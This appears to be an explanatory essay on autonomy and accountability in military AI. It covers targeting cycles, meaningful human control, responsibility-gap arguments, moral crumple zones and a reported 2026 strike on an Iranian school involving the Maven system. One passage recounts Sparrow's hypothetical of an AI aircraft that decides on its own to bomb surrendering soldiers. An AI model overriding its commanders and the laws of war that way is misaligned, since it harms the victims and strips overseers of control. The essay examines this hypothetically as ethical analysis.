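# Autonomy and accountability in military AI, and whether human-AI command models can reconcile them

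## What do autonomy and accountability mean in a military chain of command?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for many kinds of work, from supply and maintenance to selecting and attacking targets. A military organisation assumes that for each use of force there is a person who had the authority to order it and who must explain it if asked. Using AI in targeting raises a problem of command because machines now carry out parts of that work. Autonomy is a system's ability to carry out a given function without further human input. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and bear consequences for it.

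Autonomy is a property of a machine's functions, so one machine can be autonomous in some functions and not in others. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes unmanned combat aircraft that land on a carrier by themselves. Some can reportedly also identify a threat by themselves, but they then send the data to an operator, who approves or refuses the attack.

### One air strike, step by step

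In NATO practice, an air strike comes near the end of a six-phase planning cycle, though news reports tend to present it as a single act. Ekelhof pieced the cycle together from doctrine, targeting courses, exercises and conversations with more than fifty practitioners. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, condense it to four phases and mark where AI enters. In an invented example, a coalition wants to slow an enemy armoured brigade, and one option is to destroy the brigade's fuel depot.

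The decision starts far above any pilot, in the North Atlantic Council, where representatives of the member states set the campaign's political aims and approve broad sets of targets, such as military supplies and storage sites. The joint force commander, who runs the campaign, turns those aims into objectives and restrictions, for example to slow the brigade within a week and leave the town's own fuel supply alone. AI has little part in this so far. Blanchard and Bruun consider its direct use for setting operational aims mostly an ambition, although wargaming software may influence those aims indirectly.

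Target development comes next. Analysts study the enemy's fuel system as a whole to learn which depot the brigade could not do without, which can take months. They vet the target by checking that the intelligence is right and that the depot still serves the brigade. They then validate it by assessing whether the strike fits the commander's objectives, whether it complies with the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, what harm civilians might suffer, and what would follow if nobody attacked. The air component nominates the depot for a joint target list, and a board considers it, usually with a legal adviser, political advisers and representatives of the other forces present. The commander approves the target, rejects it, or suspends it if more intelligence is needed.

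Software can be used at almost all of these points. It can sift drone footage and intercepted messages, flag people whose habits resemble those of known suspects, and produce a ranked list. Israel reportedly used a system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", to recommend targets in Gaza, while a person kept the formal authority to strike. According to Ekelhof, intelligence staff do some 85 to 90 per cent of targeting work, so a tool that filters intelligence can shape a strike long before anyone picks a weapon. Software may have dropped some sites weeks before the board discusses the rest.

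Planners then match a weapon to the depot and estimate the civilian harm it would cause. Automated tools for both jobs predate the current wave of AI, including DCiDE, a program for estimating collateral damage. More recently, a US company has advertised a chatbot that helps to choose a munition. The estimate helps the commander judge proportionality, meaning whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Software may have ranked the options, but the commander gives final approval and assigns the strike to the air component.

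The air component plans the flight itself only at this stage. Its crews find the depot, fix its position, track it, target it, engage it and assess the result, and they must take feasible precautions to spare civilians. AI can help track the target or cue the weapon. Autonomous weapons operate only in this phase. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage, sometimes with image-recognition software. They can see fairly soon whether the bomb hit, but finding out whether it killed civilians may require an inspection on the ground, and the effect on the brigade may take even longer to show. Their findings inform the start of the next cycle.

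In real operations, the phases overlap, and crews compress the process for targets that appear without warning, as DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, points out in *The End of the Loop*. Much of his article concerns what human control remains when the process shrinks or software takes over parts of it.

### Advice and attack

A decision-support system gathers information, ranks options or recommends actions, but leaves the formal decision to a person. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. This definition closely follows the US directive on autonomous weapons.

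Autonomous weapons are older than modern AI. Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy*, gives the example of the Phalanx, a ship's gun that dates from the 1970s. Once a person has switched it on, it detects and fires at incoming objects whose speed and angle of approach match a preset profile, and it will destroy a friendly object that matches. The Harpy has more freedom of movement. It is a drone that circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it. Sari (2026) writes that forces have so far used such weapons mainly against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. Machine learning and better sensors will probably widen the range of both targets and places.

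What counts as autonomy depends on the definition. NATO's requires "acquired knowledge" and "an evolving situational awareness", which sounds like a description of AI and might exclude the Phalanx. Some academic definitions require a system that can change its own rules. Schraagen objects that no current weapon would qualify, and that no responsible commander would want one that did, because nobody could predict its behaviour. He prefers to call all existing systems "boundedly autonomous", meaning that people set the mission and its constraints and the machine acts within them.

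If an autonomous weapon mistakes a bus for a tank, it attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system does no harm until a person believes the output and acts on it. This is the main reason for thinking decision support is safer, but it holds only if the person is ready to doubt the output. Blanchard and Bruun warn that when operators passively approve what the software recommends, a support system becomes an autonomous weapon in practice. Some systems can be switched between the two roles. The Patriot air-defence missile, for example, has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system does. Even so, Dorsey and Bo (2025) observe in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that most of the debate has been about autonomous weapons and that support systems have drawn comparatively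 little attention.

The human role is usually described by its relation to "the loop", the decision cycle. With a human in the loop, the system needs a person's approval for each action. A human on the loop watches the system and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody takes part once the system is running.

DiNapoli wants the US Department of Defense to drop these terms, partly because whether someone is in the loop depends on how broadly the loop is defined. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop is driving the car, but only on it if the loop is keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. His more serious complaint is that the terms indicate that a person is present but not what that person understands or can do. The US Army's C-RAM gun shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, and a former operator described the human part as pressing a button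 to authorise the engagement, in a window close to the limit of human reaction. That operator is formally in the loop, and so is a commander who has spent an hour discussing the fuel depot with a lawyer. The terms can describe how a crew has configured a system, but they are weak evidence of human control.

### Command, control and the commander's intent

US doctrine treats command and control as a single term, which the U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* defines as "the exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander" over forces to accomplish a mission. Australian doctrine, the main reference for *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), separates the two words. It gives command five elements: a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and also makes decisions and leads. Control is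 a narrower authority over part of what subordinates do, used to ensure that they carry out orders. Someone steering a drone with a joystick controls it but may command nobody. A general is accountable for his command of thousands of people, even though he never directly guides their movements.

Most Western forces say they practise mission command, a style in which the commander states the purpose and limits and subordinates choose how to act. It goes back about 150 years to the Prussian army, and NATO has adopted it for the whole alliance, though Hepworth and colleagues note that armies apply it quite differently. Mission command depends on the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and desired end state.

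Suppose a captain must keep the enemy from crossing a river until noon so that a field hospital can get away. She places a platoon at the bridge, explains the purpose to its lieutenant, and forbids any fire into the village on the near bank. At nine o'clock the lieutenant sees enemy soldiers wading across a ford upstream, and the radio is dead. If he had been ordered only to hold the bridge, the platoon would stay there even though it was no longer useful. Because he knows the captain's intent, he moves the platoon to the ford, and he knows that he still may not fire into the village. If something goes wrong, investigators can question the captain about the purpose and limits she set, and the lieutenant about the choice he made within them.

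Human-AI command models, in which people set goals and limits and AI acts within them, give a machine the role of a lieutenant. It is not obvious that a machine fits this role, because mission command rests on mutual trust, shared understanding and a subordinate's duty to use initiative. When Hepworth and colleagues asked whether the principles of mission command apply to machines, they answered "yes and no" for several of them.

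### Who answers, and for what

The word "responsible" has several meanings, and people often conflate them when arguing about military AI. DiNapoli discusses an accident that helps distinguish them, although it involved neither a weapon nor AI. In August 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with an oil tanker in the Singapore Strait, and ten sailors died. Control of the steering had passed by mistake from one station on the bridge to another, and the crew did not work out what had happened in time.

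Causal responsibility covers everything that contributed to the outcome. Here that includes the crew's mistakes and the ship's touch-screen steering system, whose design made those mistakes more likely, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board. Moral responsibility requires someone who knew or ought to have known the danger and could have acted differently, so nobody can blame the touch screen itself. On that test one might excuse a badly trained sailor and blame whoever sent an unfamiliar system to sea. Legal liability depends on what a court or tribunal can establish under existing law; here the Navy charged the captain with homicide and a chief petty officer with dereliction of duty. Accountability is wider than liability, since an officer may have to explain a decision and lose a post over it without having committed any crime. In this case the crew was held accountable,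 while ProPublica found that nobody responsible for developing or deploying the steering system had faced any known consequences.

DiNapoli uses a hypothetical drone strike to try to spread accountability more fairly. A commander orders the drone to attack a man aged thirty to forty in a blue hat, inside a small map square, and the drone kills a civilian. If the square was full of men in blue hats, or the real target wore no hat, the commander and the intelligence staff should answer for a bad instruction. If the drone mistook a yellow hat for a blue one, investigators should look at the people who designed and tested it.

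This works because the mistake in the example is already identified. Investigators of a real strike may be unable to identify one, for two reasons that Blanchard and Bruun describe. First, complex AI can be a "black box", so nobody can explain why it produced a given output. Second, there is a problem of "many hands", because designers, testers, suppliers, planners and operators each make a few of the choices that shape the system's behaviour. Some writers fear that this leaves a responsibility gap, where a machine causes harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible. States agree that responsibility stays with humans and cannot pass to a machine, but this leaves open which human is responsible for which decision.

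### Meaningful human control

The best-known standard for keeping a human answerable is meaningful human control, which requires people to have enough understanding, time and power to intervene for their control over force to be real. The campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase to a 2014 international meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. States have never agreed on a definition, and Hepworth and colleagues report that the UN expert group on these weapons now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead.

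DiNapoli sets four proposed definitions side by side. They come from Article 36, the International Committee of the Red Cross, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. Four elements emerge from them:

- trained operators with good information about the weapon, the target and the surroundings;
- the means to intervene, and time to use them;
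- reliability that testing has established, so that people can predict what the system will do;
- a framework of accountability that covers the system's whole life.

The four bodies behind that list only partly agree. All of them ask for good information, but only the think tank mentions training, and it alone leaves out the power to intervene. The robot arms control committee does not list reliability. Only Article 36's version names accountability, though that might seem to be the purpose of the list. The idea that the framework should cover a system's whole life comes more from writers such as Schraagen, who wants standards for military AI to run from first design to decommissioning because early decisions constrain later ones.

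The power to intervene is the most contested element. DiNapoli rejects it as a general requirement because at least thirty countries already use defensive weapons with some autonomy, often against threats that arrive too fast for a person to stop a wrong shot. He considers control meaningful if a human can understand and shape what the system does, whether by designing and testing it, operating it or supervising it, and he holds that less involvement at one stage calls for more at another. Schraagen likewise places much of the control before launch, in the work of the hundreds of people who may take part in targeting, and doubts that one exhausted operator with seconds to act adds much. The Red Cross is not sure that control during development and deployment can make up for having little or no control while the weapon selects and attacks targets.

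Each position is right about some targets. A fuel depot does not move, so careful planners can decide nearly everything important about attacking it in advance. But a bus may join a column of trucks on a public road after the planners have finished, and then only someone who is still watching can take the bus into account.

In the strike on the depot, an analyst judged the intelligence sound, a lawyer reviewed the target, a commander accepted the expected harm, and a crew released the weapon. Forces have practical reasons for giving such steps to machines. Autonomous weapons can operate where communications fail or the danger to personnel is too great, and support software processes more data than any staff could read. Each decision a force hands over gives it more speed and reach, but then no person has made that decision and can explain it to an inquiry.

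## Does weak human oversight make an action unaccountable?

Human oversight is weak when the people in charge of a machine lack the information, the time or the means to correct it. Some critics of military AI conclude that nobody is then accountable for what the machine does. They argue that a person is responsible for an outcome only if they had some control over it and knew, or could have known, what was likely to happen, and that weak oversight removes one or both of these conditions. So if the machine kills the wrong people, nobody can fairly be blamed, which leaves a responsibility gap.

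### Where the argument comes from

Matthias (2004) named the problem in *The responsibility gap*. He starts with ordinary machines, for which the rules for assigning responsibility are clear. A manual describes what a machine will do, which passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. In a few cases nobody is to blame. Suppose a NASA technician is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. The technician did nothing wrong, and society bears the loss.

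Matthias then imagines a vehicle that steers itself and learns from the ground it has already crossed. It too falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the vehicle acted on experience it gathered on Mars. Nobody had enough control over the machine's action to take responsibility for it. Matthias thinks such cases will become more common, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, and more careful engineering would not remove them.

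He discusses the obvious remedy, having a human check the machine, in a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer. The software is meant for places that have no experienced pathologist, and if every machine came with an expert to check it, nobody would need the machine. Armed forces face the same difficulty when they buy a system because people are too slow for the task, then promise that a person will check its work.

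Matthias's gap, however, comes from unpredictability rather than weak oversight. A crew may watch a machine closely and still be unable to predict it, while a missile that nobody can recall after launch may behave exactly as its users expect. People who lose the power to intervene do not necessarily lose the foresight that responsibility also requires, and people can also exercise control before launch.

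Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the problem to war. In his example, an aircraft directed by an advanced AI bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. He stipulates that the machine did not malfunction or make a targeting error, but had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome. A human who did the same would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame and rejects each.

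The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong targets, whoever deployed it took on the risk. More importantly, a machine that learns can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares the programmers to parents, who are not responsible for what their children do after leaving their care.

Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, just as they hold an officer who orders an artillery barrage responsible for shells that land off target. Sparrow accepts this comparison for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But he argues that if the machine really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence its actions without determining them, and at some point it becomes unfair to punish the officer for what the machine does.

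The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that a machine can be punished only if it can suffer, and suffer in a way that would make people feel they had seriously wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Friction in its gears would not count, because nobody would feel that way about it. If engineers built a machine that could suffer in this sense, it would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier.

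He compares these machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for a commander to control them fully but understand too little to be responsible themselves. He believes a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to their victims or to the officer who takes the blame.

The argument depends heavily on how much autonomy the machine has. Sparrow concedes that the autonomous weapons of his day "remain analogous to other long-range weapons that may go awry", so his conclusion does not cover a ship's gun that fires at anything matching a preset profile. The argument is stronger against systems that learn in the field or interpret broad instructions.

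The accountability problem can also arise with decision support. The manager of a US Army robotics programme insisted to Sparrow that a human would approve any decision to open fire. Sparrow thought this would avoid the problem for a while, until faster combat and jammed radio links pushed forces to drop the requirement. He thought the problem could arise even with the requirement in place, because a fighter pilot may rely on a computer that marks each object on the display as friend or foe. If the mark is wrong and the pilot fires, the pilot has made the final decision but had little chance of making a better one.

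### Three ways in which nobody answers

The word "unaccountable" covers three different failures. Everyone may have acted with reasonable care, so nobody is at fault. Somebody may be at fault, but investigators cannot identify them. Or the person at fault may be known but never have to explain their actions or face any consequences.

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on technology for managing crises, divides the matter differently, into four gaps. Three arise after the harm: nobody can legitimately be blamed, the people involved cannot explain the decision, or public bodies give citizens no explanation. The fourth, the "active responsibility gap", arises earlier, when nobody is aware, capable or motivated enough to prevent the harm. Weak oversight causes this fourth gap almost by definition, but whether the other three follow depends on other things.

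Weak oversight seldom means that nobody is at fault, because somebody usually chose it. Suppose a headquarters gives one operator forty drones to supervise and ten seconds to stop each attack. The operator may be blameless when a drone hits a house. But the officers who approved the arrangement did so weeks earlier, with time to think, and they are at fault unless they had good reason to expect it to work.

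Weak oversight makes the person at fault harder to find. An operator who accepted a hundred recommendations in a shift may not remember why any one of them looked sound, and the people who chose the training data may work for a contractor abroad. But Filler (2026) points out in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that software can log the information it used and the options it rejected, whereas human decisions under stress have always been opaque. He distinguishes this traceability from accountability, which exists only when a person has to answer for what the log shows.

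Whether a known person has to answer for an action depends mostly on power. The developers of the steering system on the *John S. McCain* were not hard to identify, yet they faced no known consequences. Matthias also came to stress power, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules. Weak oversight lets powerful people excuse themselves by saying that nobody could have stopped what the machine did, although it does not create their power.

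### Does the chain of command close the gap?

Hepworth and colleagues doubt that the gap exists. They argue that because people approve a weapon's design, purchase and deployment, "a chain of responsibility is always present". In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke had already made a similar reply to Sparrow, arguing that the military hierarchy provides the means to assign responsibility for autonomous weapons.

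This refutes the idea that a weapon could act without any human decision behind it, but it does not establish that anyone in the chain was at fault. A list of the people who approved a weapon shows who contributed to the outcome and who had authority, but an investigator still has to ask what each of them knew or ought to have known. Twenty people can each make a reasonable decision and together produce a disaster. Hepworth and colleagues would also hold the whole military unit accountable. A unit can explain its actions to an inquiry, but unless particular people also face consequences, each member may feel that the matter concerns somebody else.

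The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) says without qualification that there is no moral responsibility gap, even if there is a legal one, in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, a policy note from April. In his longer October article, he qualifies the claim with "arguably". He argues that if commanders and politicians knew, or should have known, that a weapon was unpredictable and deployed it anyway, they are morally responsible for the unjust harm it does. Matthias's premise that a commander may be unable to predict what the machine will do therefore counts against him, because she can know that it is unpredictable and she controls whether to launch it.

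Miller also has an answer to the problem of many hands. In his example, a soldier reports a man digging some distance away, a drone sends back close-up video, analysts judge that the man is planting a bomb, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. Each person intentionally does one part, believing the others will do theirs, and they all share an aim. Miller holds that each is therefore responsible for their own part and jointly responsible for the man's death. This "collective" responsibility belongs to individuals, and the number of contributors excuses none of them. He adds that punishment can still vary, with commanders normally liable to more severe punishment than their subordinates.

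If software replaces the analysts, the group loses members who could share responsibility. Miller denies that a machine can hold a shared aim in the required sense, or act for moral reasons at all. He proposes redesigning jobs so that a named person has a duty, set out beforehand, to verify what the software selects. Miller's October 2025 article also considers a harder case, in which a single attacker is approaching, civilians are nearby, and the operator has an override but no time to make an informed judgement about using it. Miller looks for responsibility among the commanders who jointly decided to deploy the weapon in those conditions. That seems right, and it means that an override button is poor evidence of who should answer for the weapon's actions.

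His principle is less helpful when the commanders took a justified risk. Suppose they tested the weapon thoroughly and confined it to an area that civilians had left, but it killed a farmer who had returned. Miller separates responsibility from blameworthiness, so he can say that the commanders are responsible for the death but don't deserve blame. An inquiry can then require them to explain their decision. It is doubtful whether it should also punish them, and Sparrow's worry about fairness to officers still applies to punishment.

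Filler argues, in a chapter published by a US defence department centre for security studies, that any accountability gap comes from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice" and is not inherent in the technology. He compares a commander who trusts an algorithm without questioning it to one who orders fire on an unverified report. He also cites the naval rule that a captain loses her command if her ship is in a negligent collision while she is asleep in her cabin. The navy removes her because she failed to build a crew that could act responsibly without her.

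For AI, he divides the duties by role:

- developers answer for design limitations and biases that they could have foreseen;
- operators answer for how they use the system and for judging whether its output fits the situation;
- commanders answer for authorising its use;
- states answer for the laws and institutions that govern it.

The comparison with the captain is sound up to a point. A captain can train her officers, watch them at work and replace the bad ones. A commander who receives a targeting model from a contractor can do little of this, and may not even be allowed to see how the contractor trained it. Filler answers that the commander must then refuse to use it, because nobody may ethically or legally employ a system that they cannot reliably understand in the conditions at hand. This is a good rule, but an officer whose superiors have already bought the system and built their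 plans around it will find it hard to follow. Filler's account is also mainly about who ought to answer for harm. If an institution has negligently left a gap in accountability, nobody will answer to the victims until the institution closes it.

Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that the holder of a prestigious office accept responsibility in advance for what the machine does, so that someone is always accountable, even if that person has no other causal link to its actions. Consent makes this less unfair, since the office holder knew the terms. But victims would learn little from someone who had no part in the decision, and the people who did decide would have less reason to be careful.

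*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) takes the other side of the debate, proving that accountability is impossible for groups of humans and AI agents under formally specified conditions. The result applies only to forces that meet those conditions, so it does not show that weak oversight always leaves an accountability gap. It is still a reason to check how a force has divided work between people and machines before assuming that someone in the hierarchy can be held accountable.

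### Blame without control

These replies mostly concern who should be held accountable, but in practice people often blame whoever was closest to the machine. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame for a failure over which they had limited control, which protects the technological system at the operator's expense.

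One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. No instrument directly showed the water level, and the reading the operators relied on was wrong, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began. Newspapers still blamed human error. The presidential commission found systemic problems, but also wrote that without "human failures" this would have been a minor incident.

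The pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, were in a position closer to that of a person supervising a weapon. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and control passed to pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it. At one point the angle was so steep that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped, and it came back whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than five minutes after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

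Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor on other aircraft, yet American news reports focused on the pilots. Elish traces part of this to certification. Under the official standard, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot counts as faulty. A military rule that an operator must have a certain number of seconds to stop an attack could have the same effect, regardless of how much the operator can understand in that time.

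A person in a moral crumple zone can still be at fault. The pilots had enough information and height to recover, at least at first. In another of Elish's cases, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and the safety driver may have been watching a video. But the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's self-driving mode had switched off the car's built-in automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the driver might face charges.

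Automation does not always lead to this result, either. In the 1980s, faulty software caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses, and the blame went to the manufacturer instead of the technicians. Elish suggests this was because months of inquiry had taken place before the press took an interest, and because the technicians had no sign that anything was wrong except their patients' complaints of pain. The first reason suggests that armed forces may be able to avoid this result by investigating thoroughly before they name anyone.

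Elish chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they do not show how common the pattern is. The cases are also civilian, and she focuses mainly on how the American public assigns blame. Later work is mixed. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) finds the same pattern in current AI, where a nurse is blamed for failing to catch a medical chatbot's dangerous advice while the chatbot's provider disclaims responsibility for the harm. *The Accountability Horizon*, however, cites evidence that ordinary people spread responsibility across the humans and machines involved.

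In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated autonomous drone through ten critical situations, choosing among six actions in each. The researchers examined what happened when decision support restricted those choices, including when its advice was wrong. Neither the restrictions nor the wrong advice changed how responsible participants judged the AI or its developer to be. This was a laboratory task with no victims, and a real inquiry would have more evidence and time.

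Adding a human to a system can therefore make accountability worse. The operator bears the consequences but cannot explain the machine's behaviour, while the designers and commanders who could explain more of it are under less pressure to do so. This suits senior leaders, according to Filler, who calls AI a "moral car wash" when layers of scores and approvals let them experience a killing as technically authorised instead of as their own decision. The leaders then shift the blame to their subordinates by claiming that they lacked knowledge or control.

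### How much of the claim survives

Suppose an autonomous weapon attacks a column of trucks and destroys a bus that joined the column after launch, when nobody was watching. If the commander knew that the weapon confused buses with trucks and still used it on a busy road, she is at fault. If a contractor found the defect and hid it, the contractor is at fault, though proving it depends on records. Weak oversight contributed to the deaths in both cases, but someone is still accountable for them. Someone is at fault unless testing was thorough, the road was closed and no one had reason to expect a bus.

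*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* holds that autonomous systems need not produce a responsibility gap and that a gap is not necessarily a problem. Sparrow would accept a gap after a single accident, since war has always produced deaths for which nobody was to blame, but he objects to weapons that typically produce such deaths. However, if a force's weapon regularly destroys buses, the force can foresee that it will destroy more. By Miller's principle, whoever then keeps the weapon in service is responsible. The claim that weak oversight leaves nobody responsible is therefore false as a general rule. It holds for rare errors that careful people could not have anticipated, and perhaps for future machines as independent as the one in Sparrow's example.

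Finding the right culprit does not repair the loss of responsibility in a wider sense. *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Schwarz, 2026) treats responsibility as a relation between persons, in which whoever uses force answers to the people it affects and treats them as humans instead of data points. Schwarz draws this from the Latin root of "responsible", which means to pledge something in return. She argues that nobody has bridged the responsibility gap in a way that takes this wider meaning seriously. She thinks that work on "responsible AI" deals largely with whether a system complies with the law, and a lawful act may still be wrong. An earlier essay, *On the new demise of ethics* (2025), argues more broadly that ethics is disappearing from armed forces as AI becomes part of their basic infrastructure.

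An inquiry cannot use Schwarz's standard to decide whom to discipline, and much ordinary warfare fails it too, because a gunner firing at a map reference never considers the particular people the shell may hit. But the standard does raise the question of whether anyone had a reason for a particular attack, which the replies from the chain of command leave aside. Sparrow says grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and what that person's reasons were. The commander can tell the families of the bus passengers why she launched the weapon and why she thought the road was clear. She cannot give them a reason for the attack on the bus, because no person considered it.

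## What did the Minab school strike show about human approval?

With decision-support software, a person must approve each target, which is meant to prevent attacks that no person has considered. A strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, tests how much protection that approval provides. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, missiles hit the school and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Nearly all the evidence indicates that the United States carried out the strike. The school was on a US target list and a person probably approved the attack, yet nobody recognized the building as a school and called off the attack.

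### The morning of the strike

The air strikes began at 9.45 on a Saturday, a school day in Iran, and by ten o'clock staff were reportedly telling parents to collect their children, according to *Negligence in Action* (The American Prospect, 2026). The article puts the attack on the school a little under an hour later. Witnesses cited by Airwars (2026), which records civilian harm, give a later time. One teacher was in the yard with her preschool class at about 11.16 when a missile hit the school steps, and a second hit the building less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said that staff moved some pupils into the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the second missile hit them there.

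The school stands on the inner border of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps site, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). The Corps is part of Iran's armed forces, and the site includes a naval base that came under attack around the same time. A UN fact-finding mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the base, YAC News reported in *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). Weapons specialists identified the munition that hit the school as a Tomahawk, a US cruise missile that Iran is not known to possess. Planners give a Tomahawk its target before launch, so the missile did not select the school. The mission concluded that the building "was the intended point of impact" and ruled out a stray missile.

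Counts of the dead differ, partly because the early ones were made before many bodies had been identified. Iranian state media reported at least 175 deaths, according to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In March NPR reported at least 165 in *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Michigan Public, 2026). In April Minab's prosecutor lowered the official toll from 168 to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. The best-documented count is from Airwars, which does not accept official figures without independent confirmation. By October it had identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged thirteen or younger.

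### What the Maven Smart System does

The US military uses the Maven Smart System to combine surveillance data and pick out possible targets. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that Shabibi (2026) describes in *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars. Contractors trained algorithms on images and drone video to detect objects such as vehicles. Google withdrew in 2018, and Palantir replaced it and supplied the display. The display combines drone, radar, satellite and text feeds and is supposed to help people decide faster.

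A Pentagon official said in September 2026 that more than 100,000 personnel use Maven (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, 2026). Using one system is convenient, but it may leave fewer separate systems in which somebody could notice that a record is wrong.

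Other AI products work alongside Maven. The New York Times (2026) reported that one of them, Anthropic's language model Claude, helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. Because Maven recommends targets and does not attack them, it falls outside the definition of autonomous weapons that states have used in UN talks.

The Pentagon has not published an account of Maven's part in the Minab strike. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes (*Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person made the final decision. He was giving an informed opinion from outside the operation, and it is compatible with Bloomberg's report.

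The reported mistake at Minab was that the information about the building's use was years out of date, although the building was where the records placed it. Maven's error rate, which critics often cite, measures whether the software recognises what a camera sees. Maven does this poorly. It identifies objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent of the time in conditions such as bad weather, according to Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report that Air Force Times repeats. But even a perfect object detector could pass on the mistake reported at Minab if nobody asked it to look for signs of a school.

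### Human error or software?

The first accounts blamed people. On 11 March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which was probably a common human one. The same day, people familiar with the strike told the Washington Post that the school may have been mistaken for a military site. A week later, former military officials and others told the news site Semafor that people had overlooked clear signs of a school, according to Newser's summary, *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026).

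Bloomberg's investigation, published in September, drew on officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a post in a partisan newsletter, summarises the findings: flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed. The headline overstates this, because AI was only one of these causes and the Pentagon has not publicly blamed it.

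The two accounts contradict each other less than their headlines suggest, because both start from bad information about the building. People are responsible for keeping that information current, so an official could call the strike a human error even if software had carried the error from an old record to a list of recommended targets. The accounts differ on whether using the software made people less likely to notice the error. Bloomberg's sources say in effect it did, because the military relied on an AI system for work that used to take human analysts hours.

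Bloomberg's account deserves more weight on this point because its sources had seen more of the evidence. The first accounts appeared within three weeks of the strike, before investigators had submitted a report. But all these sources are anonymous, and many may have had something to protect. Supporters of Maven have a reason to blame careless staff, and people whose offices lost staff have a reason to blame the cuts and the software that took over the work. The finding about old intelligence is better supported, since it appears in reports from March, July and September.

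The UN mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. This is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article for the campaigning site Antiwar.com, quotes the mission's reasoning that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and that the United States targeted the building with "the requisite mental element of recklessness". Anzalone's own summary is that the US "intentionally targeted a school building". Somebody did aim at the building, but a finding of recklessness does not require that anyone knew it was a school.

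The mission did not have access to the American side of the decision. Its chair, Sara Hossain, told the Human Rights Council that her team had interviewed 73 witnesses, used satellite imagery and examined 75 documents from the Iranian government, but could not enter Iran (*HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran*, UN Geneva, 2026). The interviews also had to cover Iran's violent suppression of protests, which takes up much of the report. The mission cited civil society organisations, which considered failures in target verification the most likely cause of the strike. Its evidence is therefore stronger on where the missiles landed than on what happened in a US headquarters, and it does not settle what part Maven played.

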